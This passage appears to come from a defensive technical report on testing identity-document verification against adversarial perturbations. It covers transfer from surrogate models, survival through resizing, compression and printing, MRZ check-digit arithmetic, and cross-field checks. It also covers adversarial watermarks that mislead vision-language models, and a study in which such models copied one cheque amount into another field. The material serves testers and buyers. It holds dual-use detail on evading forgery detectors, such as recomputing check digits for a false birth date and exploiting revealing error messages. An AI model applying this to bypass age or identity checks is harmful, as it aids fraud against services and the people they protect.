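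Simple image processing helped less. Against one of the attacks, blurring raised AutoSAM's F1 from 0.256 to 0.465, still well below its normal 0.626, but slightly lowered SAFIRE's. JPEG compression raised AutoSAM's F1 only to 0.334.

The team tested one attack on the defence. They computed a perturbation against the public network from which they had built their perturbation detector, then added it to images that were already perturbed. The detector still recognised 99.9% of them, and F1 was 0.649. This is only a partial adaptive test, because the attacker used the public network instead of the trained detector and did not attack the whole system at once. An attacker with a full copy of the system might do much better.

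### Attacking an identity-document detector

None of these studies tests an attack on a detector built for identity documents. FantasyID and the zero-shot test use forged cards without perturbations, and the two attack studies use general photographs. Photographs are an imperfect substitute because the edits in them often cover whole objects, whereas a forged card may differ from a genuine one by a single digit. A perturbation then has less evidence to hide, which probably helps the attacker. But cards of one type look much alike, so a specialised detector may detect small differences that a general one would miss.

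The results for SAM suggest testing whether perturbations computed on a public model also work against detectors built from it. Several of the identity-card detectors in the survey by Das and colleagues adapt DINOv2, another public image model. If a supplier has left most of that model unchanged, an attacker may be able to compute a useful perturbation without access to the supplier's product. The same perturbation may not work on detectors built from a different model. A buyer should ask which public model the product uses and how much of it the supplier retrained.

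A tester with access to the detector should start with forged cards that it correctly rejects, because if a forgery already passes, the tester can't tell whether the perturbation works. The attack should aim to make the detector classify the whole card as genuine. The tester should also record damage to the map of altered pixels, but shouldn't count that alone as a success. The test should include cards with one altered digit and cards with a replaced portrait, with separate results for each, because the detectors in the FantasyID test handled text and faces so differently.

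The tester should then run the perturbed images through the service's real image pipeline, including its resizing and compression. If the service requires a live camera, the image must be printed or shown on a screen, which will also add printer dots or moiré that the detector could pick up. A perturbation that hides an edit in the file but fails after printing is a risk only where an attacker can inject a file.

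## Estimating whether an attack carries over to another system

Most of the attacks that worked in the earlier experiments relied on access to the target model's internals. A forger without that access can compute a perturbation on a surrogate, a similar model they can inspect, but it may not transfer to the service's model. A printer, a phone or the service's own software can also alter the image's pixels before the model receives them. A perturbation that fails against a live service may have failed for either reason, so a tester should measure separately how much each one weakens the attack.

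### Why perturbations transfer

The linear authenticity check described earlier, with 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, gives a simple picture of transfer. Suppose the surrogate and the service's check are both of this kind, but their weights have the same sign for only a share p of the pixels. The attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's score. Where the signs match, the change also raises the service's score, and elsewhere it lowers it. In total, the service's score rises by

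ε × 0.01 × 10,000 × (2p − 1)

With ε = 0.02, the surrogate's score rises by 2. The service's score rises by 1 if 75% of the signs match and by 0.4 if 60% match. If only half match, as they would by chance, the changes roughly cancel.

A forged card with a score of −1 passes once its score rises by more than 1. This takes a change of just over 0.01 per pixel on the surrogate and just over 0.05 on the service's check, where 60% of the signs match. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate would therefore fail against the service. Fooling the service would take a perturbation five times as strong in the same direction.

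For deep networks, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites research that traces transfer to how strongly the target reacts to small changes, how well the two models' gradients align, and how much the surrogate's loss varies. It also cites a finding that transferable perturbations can fill a space of about 25 dimensions. The more directions fool each model, the more likely it is that some fool both.

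Models tend to share such directions when they share parts or training. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured this on 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. They perturbed 2,000 fake images against each detector, changing each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and tested the altered images on the other 59.

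The researchers compared pairs of detectors that differed in only one factor. With AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, using the same network design raised the success rate by 22.34 percentage points. A second attack optimised the perturbation over slightly rotated, shifted, resized and noisy copies of the image. With that attack, shared pretraining added 21.25 points and shared training data added 19.03. The attack on the SAM encoder had already shown that a public model can serve as a surrogate for detectors built from it. These results suggest that public training data can also help an attacker build a good surrogate.

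An attack fails to transfer when the models respond to different features of the image. Zhao, Chen and Stamm (2021) write in *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network* that a change in a detector's training data, architecture or output classes can move the boundary around the images it accepts as unaltered. One detector may choose only between "unaltered" and "manipulated", while another has a separate class for each kind of edit. They cite evidence that changing the classes alone can stop an attack from transferring. Likewise, an attack on a document check that answers "genuine" or "forged" may not transfer to one that separates printouts, screens and digital edits.

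An attack can also overfit to the surrogate by exploiting features that other models don't share. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list overfitting, differences in architecture and differences in training objectives as reasons attacks transfer poorly between models that link images and text. Preprocessing can stop transfer too, as OCRopus's conversion to black and white did in Song and Shmatikov's tests.

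### Two studies of image forensics

Early research on forensic detectors suggested that attacks rarely transfer. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to detect whether an image had been shrunk or smoothed with a median filter. They trained one set of networks on uncompressed photographs from three cameras and another on photographs from phones and tablets. They also trained a deeper network on the camera photographs. Each test attacked 500 small grey image patches, and the attacks in the table always fooled the network they were computed on.

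| Task | Attack computed on | Attack tested on | Success at about 0.26 steps per pixel | Success at about 2.5 steps per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Camera-trained network | Phone-trained copy | 4.9% | 69.2% |
| Shrinking | Phone-trained network | Camera-trained copy | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Shrinking | Camera-trained network | Deeper network, same photographs | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Smoothing | Camera-trained network | Phone-trained copy | 4% | 84.5% |
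| Smoothing | Phone-trained network | Camera-trained copy | 7% | 94.2% |
| Smoothing | Camera-trained network | Deeper network, same photographs | 18.1% | 82.5% |

The first two rows show attacks between the same two networks in opposite directions. At the stronger setting, an attack computed on the camera-trained network fooled its copy 69.2% of the time, but the reverse attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time. So even if attacks computed on the supplier's model fail to fool a surrogate, attacks computed on the surrogate may still fool the supplier's model.

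Barni and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples generally do not transfer in image forensics, and that keeping a detector secret might therefore protect it. They warned that stronger attacks could transfer better. The table lends some support to this warning, since the stronger smoothing attacks transferred well in every pairing.

A team that included two of the same researchers later showed how to make many of these attacks transfer (Li, Tondi and colleagues, 2020, *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*). They noted that popular attack software looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. The altered image then lies just across the surrogate's boundary, so another model with a slightly different boundary may still classify it as manipulated. To prevent this, they continued the attack until the surrogate's raw score for "unaltered"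 exceeded its score for "manipulated" by a chosen margin.

They retested the camera-trained network and the deeper network as a pair on the shrinking task. The table gives the results for one attack method and shows distortion as a typical change per pixel, converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

| Required margin on the surrogate | Success on the deeper network | Typical change, in brightness steps |
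|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 82.4% | 1.3 |
| 80 | 85.2% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 80.4% | 5.1 |

Transfer improved as the images became more distorted, but distortion alone does not explain the gain. In 2018, a change of about 2.5 steps succeeded only 0.2% of the time on the same pair of designs. In 2020, a change of about 1.3 steps, designed to reach a larger margin, succeeded 82.4% of the time. Success dropped slightly at the largest margin, possibly because some images moved so far that they crossed the second network's boundary twice and were again classified as "manipulated".

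Transfer remained difficult between some pairs of networks. When Li and colleagues computed the shrinking attack on the deeper network and tested it on the shallower one, success rose only to about 20%. When the networks differed in both design and training photographs, the best result on this task was 40%, with a typical change of about seven steps. A change that large might be visible as grain on the plain parts of a card and could trigger other checks. A secret detector can still be harder to attack than a public one, but a failed test with a minimal perturbation is poor evidence of how much harder.

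The task in these studies was to detect whether someone had processed an entire patch, which is much simpler than finding one altered digit on a card. The studies are mainly useful to a tester as a warning about attack strength. A transfer test should include several levels of distortion and several margins on the surrogate.

### How to measure transfer

The tester should compute every perturbed image before using the target, save it in an ordinary image format and leave it unchanged afterwards. The tester should choose which version to save using only results from the surrogate. If the tester tries several versions on the target and keeps the best one, the test measures an attack with repeated queries and needs a limit on attempts.

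As in the earlier tests, the tester should count only images that the target handles correctly when clean, and subtract the error rate that random noise or an unoptimised mark of similar strength causes on the same images.

Suppose a text recognition system reads the birth date correctly on 276 of 300 clean specimen cards. Of those 276, it misreads 11 (4.0%) after a tester adds random noise and 39 (14.1%) after the tester instead adds a perturbation computed on a surrogate model. The perturbation therefore accounts for about 10 percentage points more error than noise does. A tester who skipped the noise comparison and included the 24 cards misread when clean might report 63 errors out of 300, or 21%.

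Most of the 39 errors may be harmless if the attacker needs an adult birth year. If only 6 of them contain such a year, the rate for that goal is 6/276, or 2.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Even if no card had produced an adult year, a true rate of about 1% would still be possible. A tester who wants to rule out rarer failures needs more cards.

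Han and colleagues followed most of this procedure when they tested whether their adversarial watermarks transferred to another model. They reused the saved images from 200 document pages without adjusting them to the new model, and counted only the questions that this model had answered correctly on the clean page. Because several questions shared a page, they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole pages, which avoids treating related errors as independent. A tester who examines several fields on each card should resample whole cards for the same reason.

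| Attack computed on | Attack tested on | Ordinary watermark | Adversarial watermark | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternVL2.5-2B | 12.06% | 50.07% | 38.01 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 with Mistral | LLaVA-v1.6 with Vicuna | 24.17% | 66.28% | 42.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6.06% | 17.09% | 11.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | 9.46% | 12.29% | 2.83 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.20% | 11.35% | 6.15 |

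The attack transferred well from the larger InternVL model to the smaller one, whose image encoder has the same architecture but different weights. It also transferred well between two versions of LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, that combine the same type of encoder with different language models. However, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B worked on almost every question for that model but transferred only weakly to a smaller model in the same family.

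Transfer between families was weaker still. After the attack computed on Qwen, InternVL gave a wrong or unusable answer to 12.29% of eligible questions, or about 100 of 814. An ordinary watermark already caused about 77 of those failures. The other 23 or so may reflect real transfer, but a test with random noise in the watermark strokes would make this clearer. For the attack computed on InternVL and tested on Qwen, the ordinary watermark explains a little under half of the failures.

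A tester needs to try random changes on each target model as a baseline, because a large drop in accuracy can also mean that the target is fragile, not that a computed pattern has transferred. Nguyen and Le built their combined attack on text, boxes and pixels against LayoutLMv3, then tested it on other models that label words on scanned forms. The F1 scores of LayoutLMv2 and GeoLayoutLM fell by 55.5% and 53.6%, nearly twice the drop on LayoutLMv3. This suggests that the two models were simply more fragile, especially as the attack had replaced some of the characters. ERNIE-Layout lost less than 7% in every test. Computed shifts did more damage than random ones, so part of the effect did transfer.

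### What the 2026 benchmark adds

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred methods for making perturbations transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested many of them under the same conditions on 1,000 everyday photographs. They computed the perturbations on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and changed each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps, unless a method required something else. The table compares some of the results with those on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer that divides the image into patches.

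| Attack | Attacker's goal | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Any wrong label | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MEF | Any wrong label | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | Any wrong label | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| SU | One chosen label | 100.0% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| OPS | One chosen label | 84.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% |
| L2T | One chosen label | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% |

I-FGSM, which Barni and colleagues used at two strengths, repeatedly follows the surrogate's gradient and tends to overfit to the surrogate. More successful methods avoid depending on one exact image or version of the surrogate. MEF looks for a perturbation that still works when the perturbation is changed slightly, while OPS and L2T calculate the attack over many transformed copies of the image. A supplier's claim that "transfer attacks" failed therefore means little unless the supplier names the method.

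Forcing a chosen label was much harder than causing any error, although the best results were still substantial. Making a model read a false date from a card is harder in one way, because the model must output the whole string correctly, but it may be easier in another, because the attacker can change a single digit and may be able to use any of several years. The benchmark does not show which effect is larger. Its results suggest that a test limited to arbitrary misreadings would overstate the risk of a false date, and that forgery detectors may be more exposed because one wrong answer is enough.

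Wang and colleagues also found that some earlier papers had made unfair comparisons, testing a new method only against weak ones or against methods of a completely different kind. Under equal conditions, several newer attacks did worse than the older VMI-FGSM, which averaged 52.7%, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM. Updated versions of the ResNet models are more robust than the originals, so two tests on "ResNet-50" may not be comparable. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting how much computation each attack uses, since some methods improve transfer by calculating many more gradients.

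The benchmark's averages include the source model, where most attacks succeed almost every time. Leaving that model out lowers the average for I-FGSM from 27.7% to 21.7%. The success rate also counts every misclassified image, including those the model would get wrong without an attack. One model, trained on adversarial images, has error rates of about 40% under nearly all the weaker attacks, probably because it misclassifies about the same share of clean photographs. A reader could easily mistake these ordinary errors for successful transfer.

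### Choosing surrogates

No tester can try every model an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel propose choosing some surrogates that resemble the target and some that do not, so that the tests cover different weaknesses. They measure resemblance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two models agree on which images in a shared set are similar. Since most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, they suggest treating a score above about 0.55 as close and one below about 0.35 as distant. They recommend at least three surrogates and preferably five or more.

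The proposal is reasonable, but Cox and Bunzel did not test how well it predicts successful attacks. It also requires the target's internal responses, which a supplier has and a buyer usually doesn't. A buyer can instead test with the public model the supplier built the product on and with several unrelated models.

Results from Mamede and colleagues show why using several surrogates matters. Averaged over all surrogates other than the target itself, the success rate was 7.21% with AutoAttack and 19.52% with the attack that used transformed copies. But at least one perturbed version of an image fooled the target 64.48% of the time on average, even when the researchers excluded surrogates that used the target's network design or whose training data included all the target's fake images.

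That figure describes an attacker with many attempts. It takes the best result from 60 or 80 perturbed versions of each fake image (the number depends on the target's training data). At three attempts per account, trying 60 versions could use up 20 accounts. An attacker with only one attempt doesn't know which version will work, so the 19.52% average is a better starting point, although a well-chosen surrogate could raise it. The test also allowed surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, which may account for much of the success.

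An attacker can also combine surrogates in advance. Zhao and colleagues trained an image generator against several forensic detectors with different designs and class lists, so that all of them would accept its output as unaltered. They report that the images also fooled detectors with unfamiliar architectures and training data. A tester should include at least one attack of this kind, because withstanding it as well as the single-surrogate attacks is a much harder test for the service.

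### Rounding, compression and resizing

Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the model must get the perturbation through the image pipeline. The first obstacle is rounding, because ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps. The weaker attack by Barni and colleagues changed pixels by about 0.26 of a step, so rounding would usually restore the original image exactly. Their tables use unrounded images, so the 4.9% transfer rate is for a perturbation that would not survive being saved in an ordinary file. Across their attacks overall, they found that rounding mainly reduced success on the source model and had little effect on transfer. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPEG files before testing them, since some studies still skip this step.

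JPEG compression can remove some perturbations and enlarge others because of the rounding described earlier. Suppose it rounds the strength of a wave pattern to the nearest multiple of 10. On blank paper, where the strength is 0, a perturbation that adds 3 disappears because 3 rounds to 0. At the edge of a letter, the strength might be 24, which rounds to 20. Adding 3 makes it 27, which rounds to 30, so compression enlarges the difference from 3 to 10. This may be why perturbations on the edges of letters kept more of their effect after compression in Chen and Xu's test than those spread across the whole line.

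Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 6 steps and lowers the next by 6, halving the width cancels the change, but if it raises both by 6, the change survives. Coarse patterns therefore survive shrinking better than fine ones, though people are more likely to notice them.

Han and colleagues tested this on 96 document pages by limiting the length of each image's longer side before the model received it. They also optimised a second set of perturbations over several image sizes at once to account for resizing. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that each set made incorrect.

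| Model | Longer side, in pixels | Ordinary watermark | Standard attack | Attack that anticipates resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original size | 4.23% | 97.62% | 85.98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | At most 1,920 | 7.65% | 25.33% | 40.90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | At most 1,600 | 6.10% | 19.63% | 22.81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | At most 1,280 | 9.09% | 16.58% | 32.89% |
| InternVL2.5 | Original size | 9.42% | 72.02% | 69.25% |
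| InternVL2.5 | At most 1,920 | 10.50% | 67.40% | 67.68% |
| InternVL2.5 | At most 1,600 | 10.44% | 62.91% | 66.48% |
| InternVL2.5 | At most 1,280 | 10.83% | 48.89% | 63.89% |

Resizing removed most of the standard attack's effect on Qwen but much less of its effect on InternVL. One likely reason is that InternVL's software already resizes each page to fit its tiles, so the attack was designed to work despite substantial resizing. Qwen normally keeps the image close to its original size.

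Designing the attack to withstand resizing restored some of its success on Qwen, but the effect varied with image size. The success rate rose by 16 points at the smallest size and 3 points at 1,600 pixels, but fell at the original size. On InternVL, the new attack recovered about two-thirds of the success lost to resizing at 1,280 pixels and about two-fifths at 1,600. It recovered almost nothing at 1,920, where the standard attack had lost less than 5 points. A service that relies on resizing for protection should therefore test it against attacks designed to withstand it, using the exact image size the service uses. It also needs to check that birth dates are still legible in the smaller image.

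Perspective correction makes resizing less predictable because it depends on where the software finds the corners of the card. An attacker who uploads a flat, neatly cropped image can avoid much of this uncertainty. A photograph taken at an angle would need a perturbation that works over a range of positions. The more transferable attack in the deepfake study took a modest version of this approach, using rotations of up to 3 degrees and small shifts and changes of scale. It also required a margin on the surrogate, so the study does not show which of these features improved transfer.

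### Printing, photographing and injection

Printing loses much more fine detail than saving a file does. A simple black-and-white printer makes grey from black dots. With four dots per image pixel, it can print only five shades, about 64 brightness steps apart. It therefore cannot reproduce a 3-step change in one pixel, although it can approximate a change in average brightness over a larger area.

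The tester should use the same printed card throughout and photograph it several times with different phones and lighting. A print of the card without the perturbation serves as the control, because printing and photographing can themselves cause reading errors or trigger the authenticity checks.

Results for individual prints matter as well as the average. Suppose a tester photographs 100 perturbed prints ten times each, and 10% of the photographs succeed. If ten prints work every time and the others never do, a randomly chosen print has a 10% chance of success however often the applicant tries. If every print works in one photograph out of ten, three independent attempts have a 27% chance of at least one success. A service that allows retakes should therefore report success per applicant, using the number of attempts it permits.

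Because injection bypasses the printer and the camera, the only remaining obstacles are the difference between the attacker's model and the service's, and the service's own processing of the file. That processing normally gives the same result for the same file, so an attacker who learns the steps can account for them when computing the perturbation.

A tester with the supplier's help can follow one set of images through the whole chain. Suppose 200 forged cards carry perturbations, and 180 of them fool the surrogate. The service's model accepts 40 when given the same pixels, 22 after the service's normal resizing and compression, and 3 after printing and photographing. The success rate is 11% for injected files and 1.5% for cards held up to a camera. A live-capture service that reports only the lower rate is assuming that it detects every injection. If it detects 90% of injected files, regardless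 of their content, about 1.1% of the injected forgeries would still get through, close to the rate for printed ones.

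## Cross-checking fields and using independent readers

A perturbation that survives the image pipeline and makes the text reader misread a field can still fail if the service reads the same fact elsewhere on the document. To pass the age check, the 17-year-old would then need both readings to give the same false birth year.

### Facts that a document repeats

ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), the international standard for passports, includes a specimen passport for Anna Maria Eriksson of Utopia. The printed part of the page gives her birth date as 12 AUG 74, and the MRZ repeats it as 740812, followed by a check digit, 2. The MRZ also repeats her name, nationality, sex, passport number and expiry date. It does not repeat her place of birth or the date of issue, so the service has nothing on the page to compare them with.

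North American driving licences use a barcode instead. AAMVA (2025), the association of the region's motor vehicle authorities, requires it to contain the holder's name, birth date, address, eye colour and height, and the licence's number, issue date and expiry date. Software decodes the barcode by fixed rules and uses error correction to recover data from scratched cards, so slight changes to the pixels are unlikely to turn one valid birth date into another. Heavier damage is more likely to make the barcode unreadable, which helps an attacker if the service then skips the comparison. AAMVA lists deliberately destroying a card's stored data among the threats to licences.

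Software can convert dates to one format and must then require an exact match, because a rule that ignores one wrong character would accept 2004 as a match for 2009. Names need more tolerance because ICAO's rules for the MRZ remove apostrophes and accents (D'ARTAGNAN becomes DARTAGNAN) and shorten names that don't fit. Some genuine passports also contain mistakes, and ICAO has a scheme for countries to publish lists of them, including wrong check digits and MRZ fields that differ from the printed page. A mismatch is therefore a good reason for a human review but doesn't prove forgery.

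### How check digits work

To calculate a check digit, ICAO multiplies the characters of a field by the repeating weights 7, 3 and 1, adds the products and takes the remainder after division by 10. For the specimen's birth date, the calculation is:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 7 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 49 | 12 | 0 | 56 | 3 | 2 |

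The products add up to 122, so the check digit is 2.

If the software misreads one digit, the total changes by the size of the error multiplied by 7, 3 or 1. The error is between 1 and 9, and multiplying it by any of these weights never gives a multiple of 10. The remainder therefore always changes, so the check digit detects every single-digit substitution.

Check digits protect letters less well than digits. ICAO gives A to Z the values 10 to 35, so G counts as 16. If the software reads G as 6, the value falls by 10 and the check digit still matches. A tester should include this pair for any passport whose numbers mix letters and digits.

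Errors in several characters can also cancel out. A passport holder born on 12 May 2009 has 090512 in the MRZ, with the check digit 7. The date 980512 also gives 7, so this digit would not reveal that the year had been misread as 1998. The MRZ ends with another check digit, which covers several fields together and applies different weights to the birth date. It would reveal this error, though it misses other combinations.

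Against a deliberate and consistent change, check digits only add characters for the attacker to alter, because the formula is public. An attacker who wants the software to read the year as 2004 can calculate that the date becomes 040512 and its check digit becomes 2. The final check digit happens to stay the same, so the attack has to change how the software reads three characters: the last digit of the printed year, the same digit in the MRZ and the check digit after the date. At the 90% success rate per character assumed earlier, all three misreadings succeed 73% of the time.

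### The closest commercial test

Banks have a similar safeguard because a cheque gives the amount in both digits and words. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, tested commercial cheque-reading software licensed from companies that supply most of the major US banks. The software converts the image to black and white, then uses one model to read the digits and another to read the words. It flags the cheque if the amounts differ or if either model has low confidence.

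The researchers couldn't see inside the models, but they could see confidence scores for the most probable amounts. Each pixel had to be either black or white, which ruled out faint noise, so they flipped a small number of pixels along the edges of the writing, where the changes were hard to notice. They counted an attack as successful only when both models returned the same wrong amount.

This happened on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. In one example, the software read $401 as $701 in both places, with at least 80% confidence. The paper classes 76.5% of the successes as high-confidence, meaning that each model gave the wrong amount at least 50% confidence. That percentage doesn't correspond to a whole number of cheques out of 19 (13 out of 17 would fit), so it is best treated as approximate. For these cheques, the averages were:

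| Reading | Queries | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in digits | 1,615 | 11.77 |
| Amount in words | 8,757 | 14.85 |

The cheque images were about 1,000 pixels wide, so these changes were tiny, but the attack needed many queries. An attacker limited to three attempts per account would need more than 3,400 accounts for one average cheque, and probably more without the confidence scores. The averages also exclude the queries spent on the 92 cheques where the attack failed.

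Balkanski and colleagues counted an attack as successful if both models returned the same wrong amount, whatever that amount was. Their task was therefore closer to the 17-year-old's than to that of a fraudster who needs one exact birth date. They give no success rate for either reading alone, so the paper doesn't show how much protection the second reading added. They also gave the models image files directly, without printing and photographing the altered cheques.

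A single reading of printed text was much easier to change. The researchers attacked Tesseract 4.1.1 on 100 four-letter English words that it had read correctly. For about half of them, flipping one pixel made it return a different English word. The attacks changed "race" to "rate" and "cape" to "tape". The effect depended on which pixel was flipped. For "idle", most single-pixel flips made Tesseract more confident in the correct reading.

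The researchers counted only dictionary words as successes, which they suggest limited the attack because most combinations of letters are not words. Any combination of digits is a number, so document numbers may be easier to change. The results also show that converting images to black and white offers little protection against an attack designed with that conversion in mind.

### How much a second reading helps

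Suppose an attack makes the software read the chosen false date from the printed field in 20% of attempts, and from the MRZ, with a matching check digit, also in 20%. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attempts. If the MRZ reading fails every time the printed one does, both occur in 20%, and the comparison adds no protection. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(printed reading fails) × P(MRZ reading fails, given that the printed reading failed)

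If the MRZ reading fails in half of the cases where the printed reading does, for example, the combined rate is 10%.

Two readings can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if neither influences the other. Suppose half of the photographs are clear and the attack never works on them, while on the blurred half each reading fails independently 40% of the time. Each reading then fails in 20% of all attempts, so if failures were independent overall, both would fail in 4%. But both fail in 16% of the blurred photographs, which is 8% of all attempts.

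A phone captures the printed date and the MRZ in the same image, so blur, glare and compression can affect both. A dedicated passport reader can reduce this problem by also taking a near-infrared image, since ICAO requires the MRZ characters to be readable in that light. Models built on the same public image encoder may also fail on the same perturbation.

A tester can measure how much errors in the two readings depend on each other by recording each reading separately. Suppose each reading returns the chosen false date in 40 of 200 attempts. If the errors were independent, both readings would return that date in about 8 attempts. If both return it in 24, the second reading fails in 60% of the cases where the first does, and multiplying the two separate rates would understate the risk of both failing by a factor of three.

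Error messages that reveal which reading was wrong also help an attacker. If each new attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding on the printed date and an independent 20% chance on the MRZ, it has a 4% chance of succeeding on both. An attacker who learns only that the card failed therefore needs 25 attempts on average. An attacker who learns which reading was wrong can work on the date until it succeeds, leave it unchanged and then work on the MRZ, which takes about 10 attempts in total. This works best with uploaded files because their results are repeatable.

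A service can also read one field with two different readers and compare the results, which helps with facts that the document shows only once. This would have caught most of the Tesseract perturbations described earlier, since they did not fool other recognisers. But an attacker who knows both readers can design a perturbation to fool both, so the tester should try that too.

Extra readings also mean that more honest applicants need a review. If two readers each got 92.72% of fields right, like the automatic reader mentioned earlier, and made unrelated mistakes, both would be right on 86%. For each field compared, the check would then fail for about 1,400 of every 10,000 applicants without any attack. MRZ readers may be more accurate, but a supplier should report the share of genuine documents that its comparison flags.

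### When one model reads both fields

When a vision-language model returns the printed date and the MRZ date in one answer, the two readings are not independent, because the model's input contains both dates before it writes either. An October 2026 study of cheques suggests that this can make the comparison unreliable even without an attack.

Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, collected 722 cheques on which the amount in digits differed from the amount in words. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, two general-purpose models that are no longer the newest, to read both amounts. A model's readings of the two amounts matched on 4.0% to 9.7% of cheques, depending on the model and the collection of cheques, so a bank that compared the readings would have missed those discrepancies.

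The researchers then varied the images for one collection of 243 cheques. The table shows how often each model returned equal amounts.

| Image given to the model | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cheque | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Whole cheque, with a coloured box around each amount | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Separate crop for each amount | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Amount in words blacked out when the model had to read it | 6.2% | 5.8% |
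| Amount in digits blacked out when the model had to read it | 73.7% | 49.0% |

In the last row, the number the model had to read was not visible, but the same cheque's amount in words was. The model often returned one amount for both instead of reporting that the number was unreadable. For 119 of the 243 cheques, the collection lists only one amount, and the researchers counted the missing one as zero. This doesn't explain the result, because on the 124 cheques with two different recorded amounts, the rates in the last row were 71.0% for GPT-4.1 and 52.4% for Claude.

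Choi and colleagues point out that equal answers do not prove that the model copied one amount from the other. It may have misread difficult handwriting or guessed because of the black box. The cause matters less for a consistency check than the result, which is that two different facts on the page became equal values in the output.

Cropping is not a complete solution either. When the researchers cropped only the amount in digits, equal answers fell to 0.4% for GPT-4.1 and 1.6% for Claude. When they cropped only the amount in words, the rates rose to 16.0% and 15.2%. Overlap between the crops may explain this. Their coordinates overlapped by 80 pixels, half the width of the digit crop, so a crop of one amount could include part of the other.

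The models' stated confidence was a poor warning of errors. When GPT-4.1 returned equal amounts in a separate test, its confidence in the amount in digits averaged 94.9 out of 100, compared with 83.7 across all the cheques. Keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 90 reduced its accuracy on that amount from 67.9% to 63.5%. Adding a picture of one set of worked examples to the request reduced equal answers from 7.0% to 0.4% for Claude but increased them from 2.9% to 9.5% for GPT-4.1.

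Nobody has published the same test on identity documents. If a model behaved the same way on them, an attacker could cover the printed birth year and alter only the MRZ. Suppose the model misreads the MRZ as planned in 20% of attempts and then returns equal values 71% of the time, as GPT-4.1 did on the 124 cheques. The attack would succeed in about 14% of attempts, compared with 4% if the two readings were independent. Printed dates are much clearer than handwriting, so the real figure could be lower.

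A safer design crops the two fields so they don't overlap and reads them in separate requests, preferably with different models. The MRZ suits a specialised reader because ICAO allows only 37 characters in a single typeface. Ordinary code should then calculate the check digits and compare the dates, so no model has to judge whether they agree.

A tester can check the design with specimen cards that show different dates in the two places. If the service reports a match on 10 of 200 such cards, its comparison misses 5% of mismatches even without any perturbation. The tester should then repeat the test with one date covered. The correct output for that date is "unreadable", and any other output is an error.

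### False data that agree

All these comparisons detect only disagreement, so they can expose a forger who repaints the printed birth date and forgets the MRZ, but not one who changes both and calculates the right check digits. A website like OnlyFake can fill in every copy of a date from the same template. Barcodes alone don't prevent this, because AAMVA requires the standard data in them to be unencrypted and publishes the format. More accurate or more independent readers don't help when all the fields on a forged card agree, because the software already reads them correctly.

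To detect consistent false data, the service needs information the forger could not write, such as data signed by the issuer or the issuer's own records. NIST treats this as a separate task from examining the document. Even at the lowest of its three assurance levels, a service must check the applicant's core details against "authoritative or credible sources". These details include a government identifier, such as a passport or licence number, and should normally include the name and birth date.

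A record check can expose both a forgery and a misreading. If a perturbation makes the software read a birth year of 2009 as 2004, the result will not match the issuer's record, which the image cannot change. The check also catches a false birth date typed in as a fallback.

This works only if the service compares the birth date. ICAO notes that the MRZ can supply search terms for a database, but a service might send just the document number and learn only that the passport exists and nobody has reported it stolen. The reply would be the same for a birth year of 2009 or 2004. A buyer should ask which fields the source compares, and whether it holds the issuer's data or a copy that may be out of date. A service that accepts thousands of document types is unlikely to have access to records for all of them, so it should report results separately for documents with and without a record check.

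A matching record shows that the details belong to a real document, but not that the applicant is its owner. AAMVA's list of threats includes people who use a lookalike's genuine licence and people who obtain a genuine licence by fraud. A forger can also copy a real person's details onto a card with a different portrait. All three would pass a check of names, dates and numbers. NIST therefore requires a separate step to confirm that the applicant is the rightful owner, for example by comparing faces. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* also calls for a check that the person is not recorded as dead, which can expose some uses of stolen identities.

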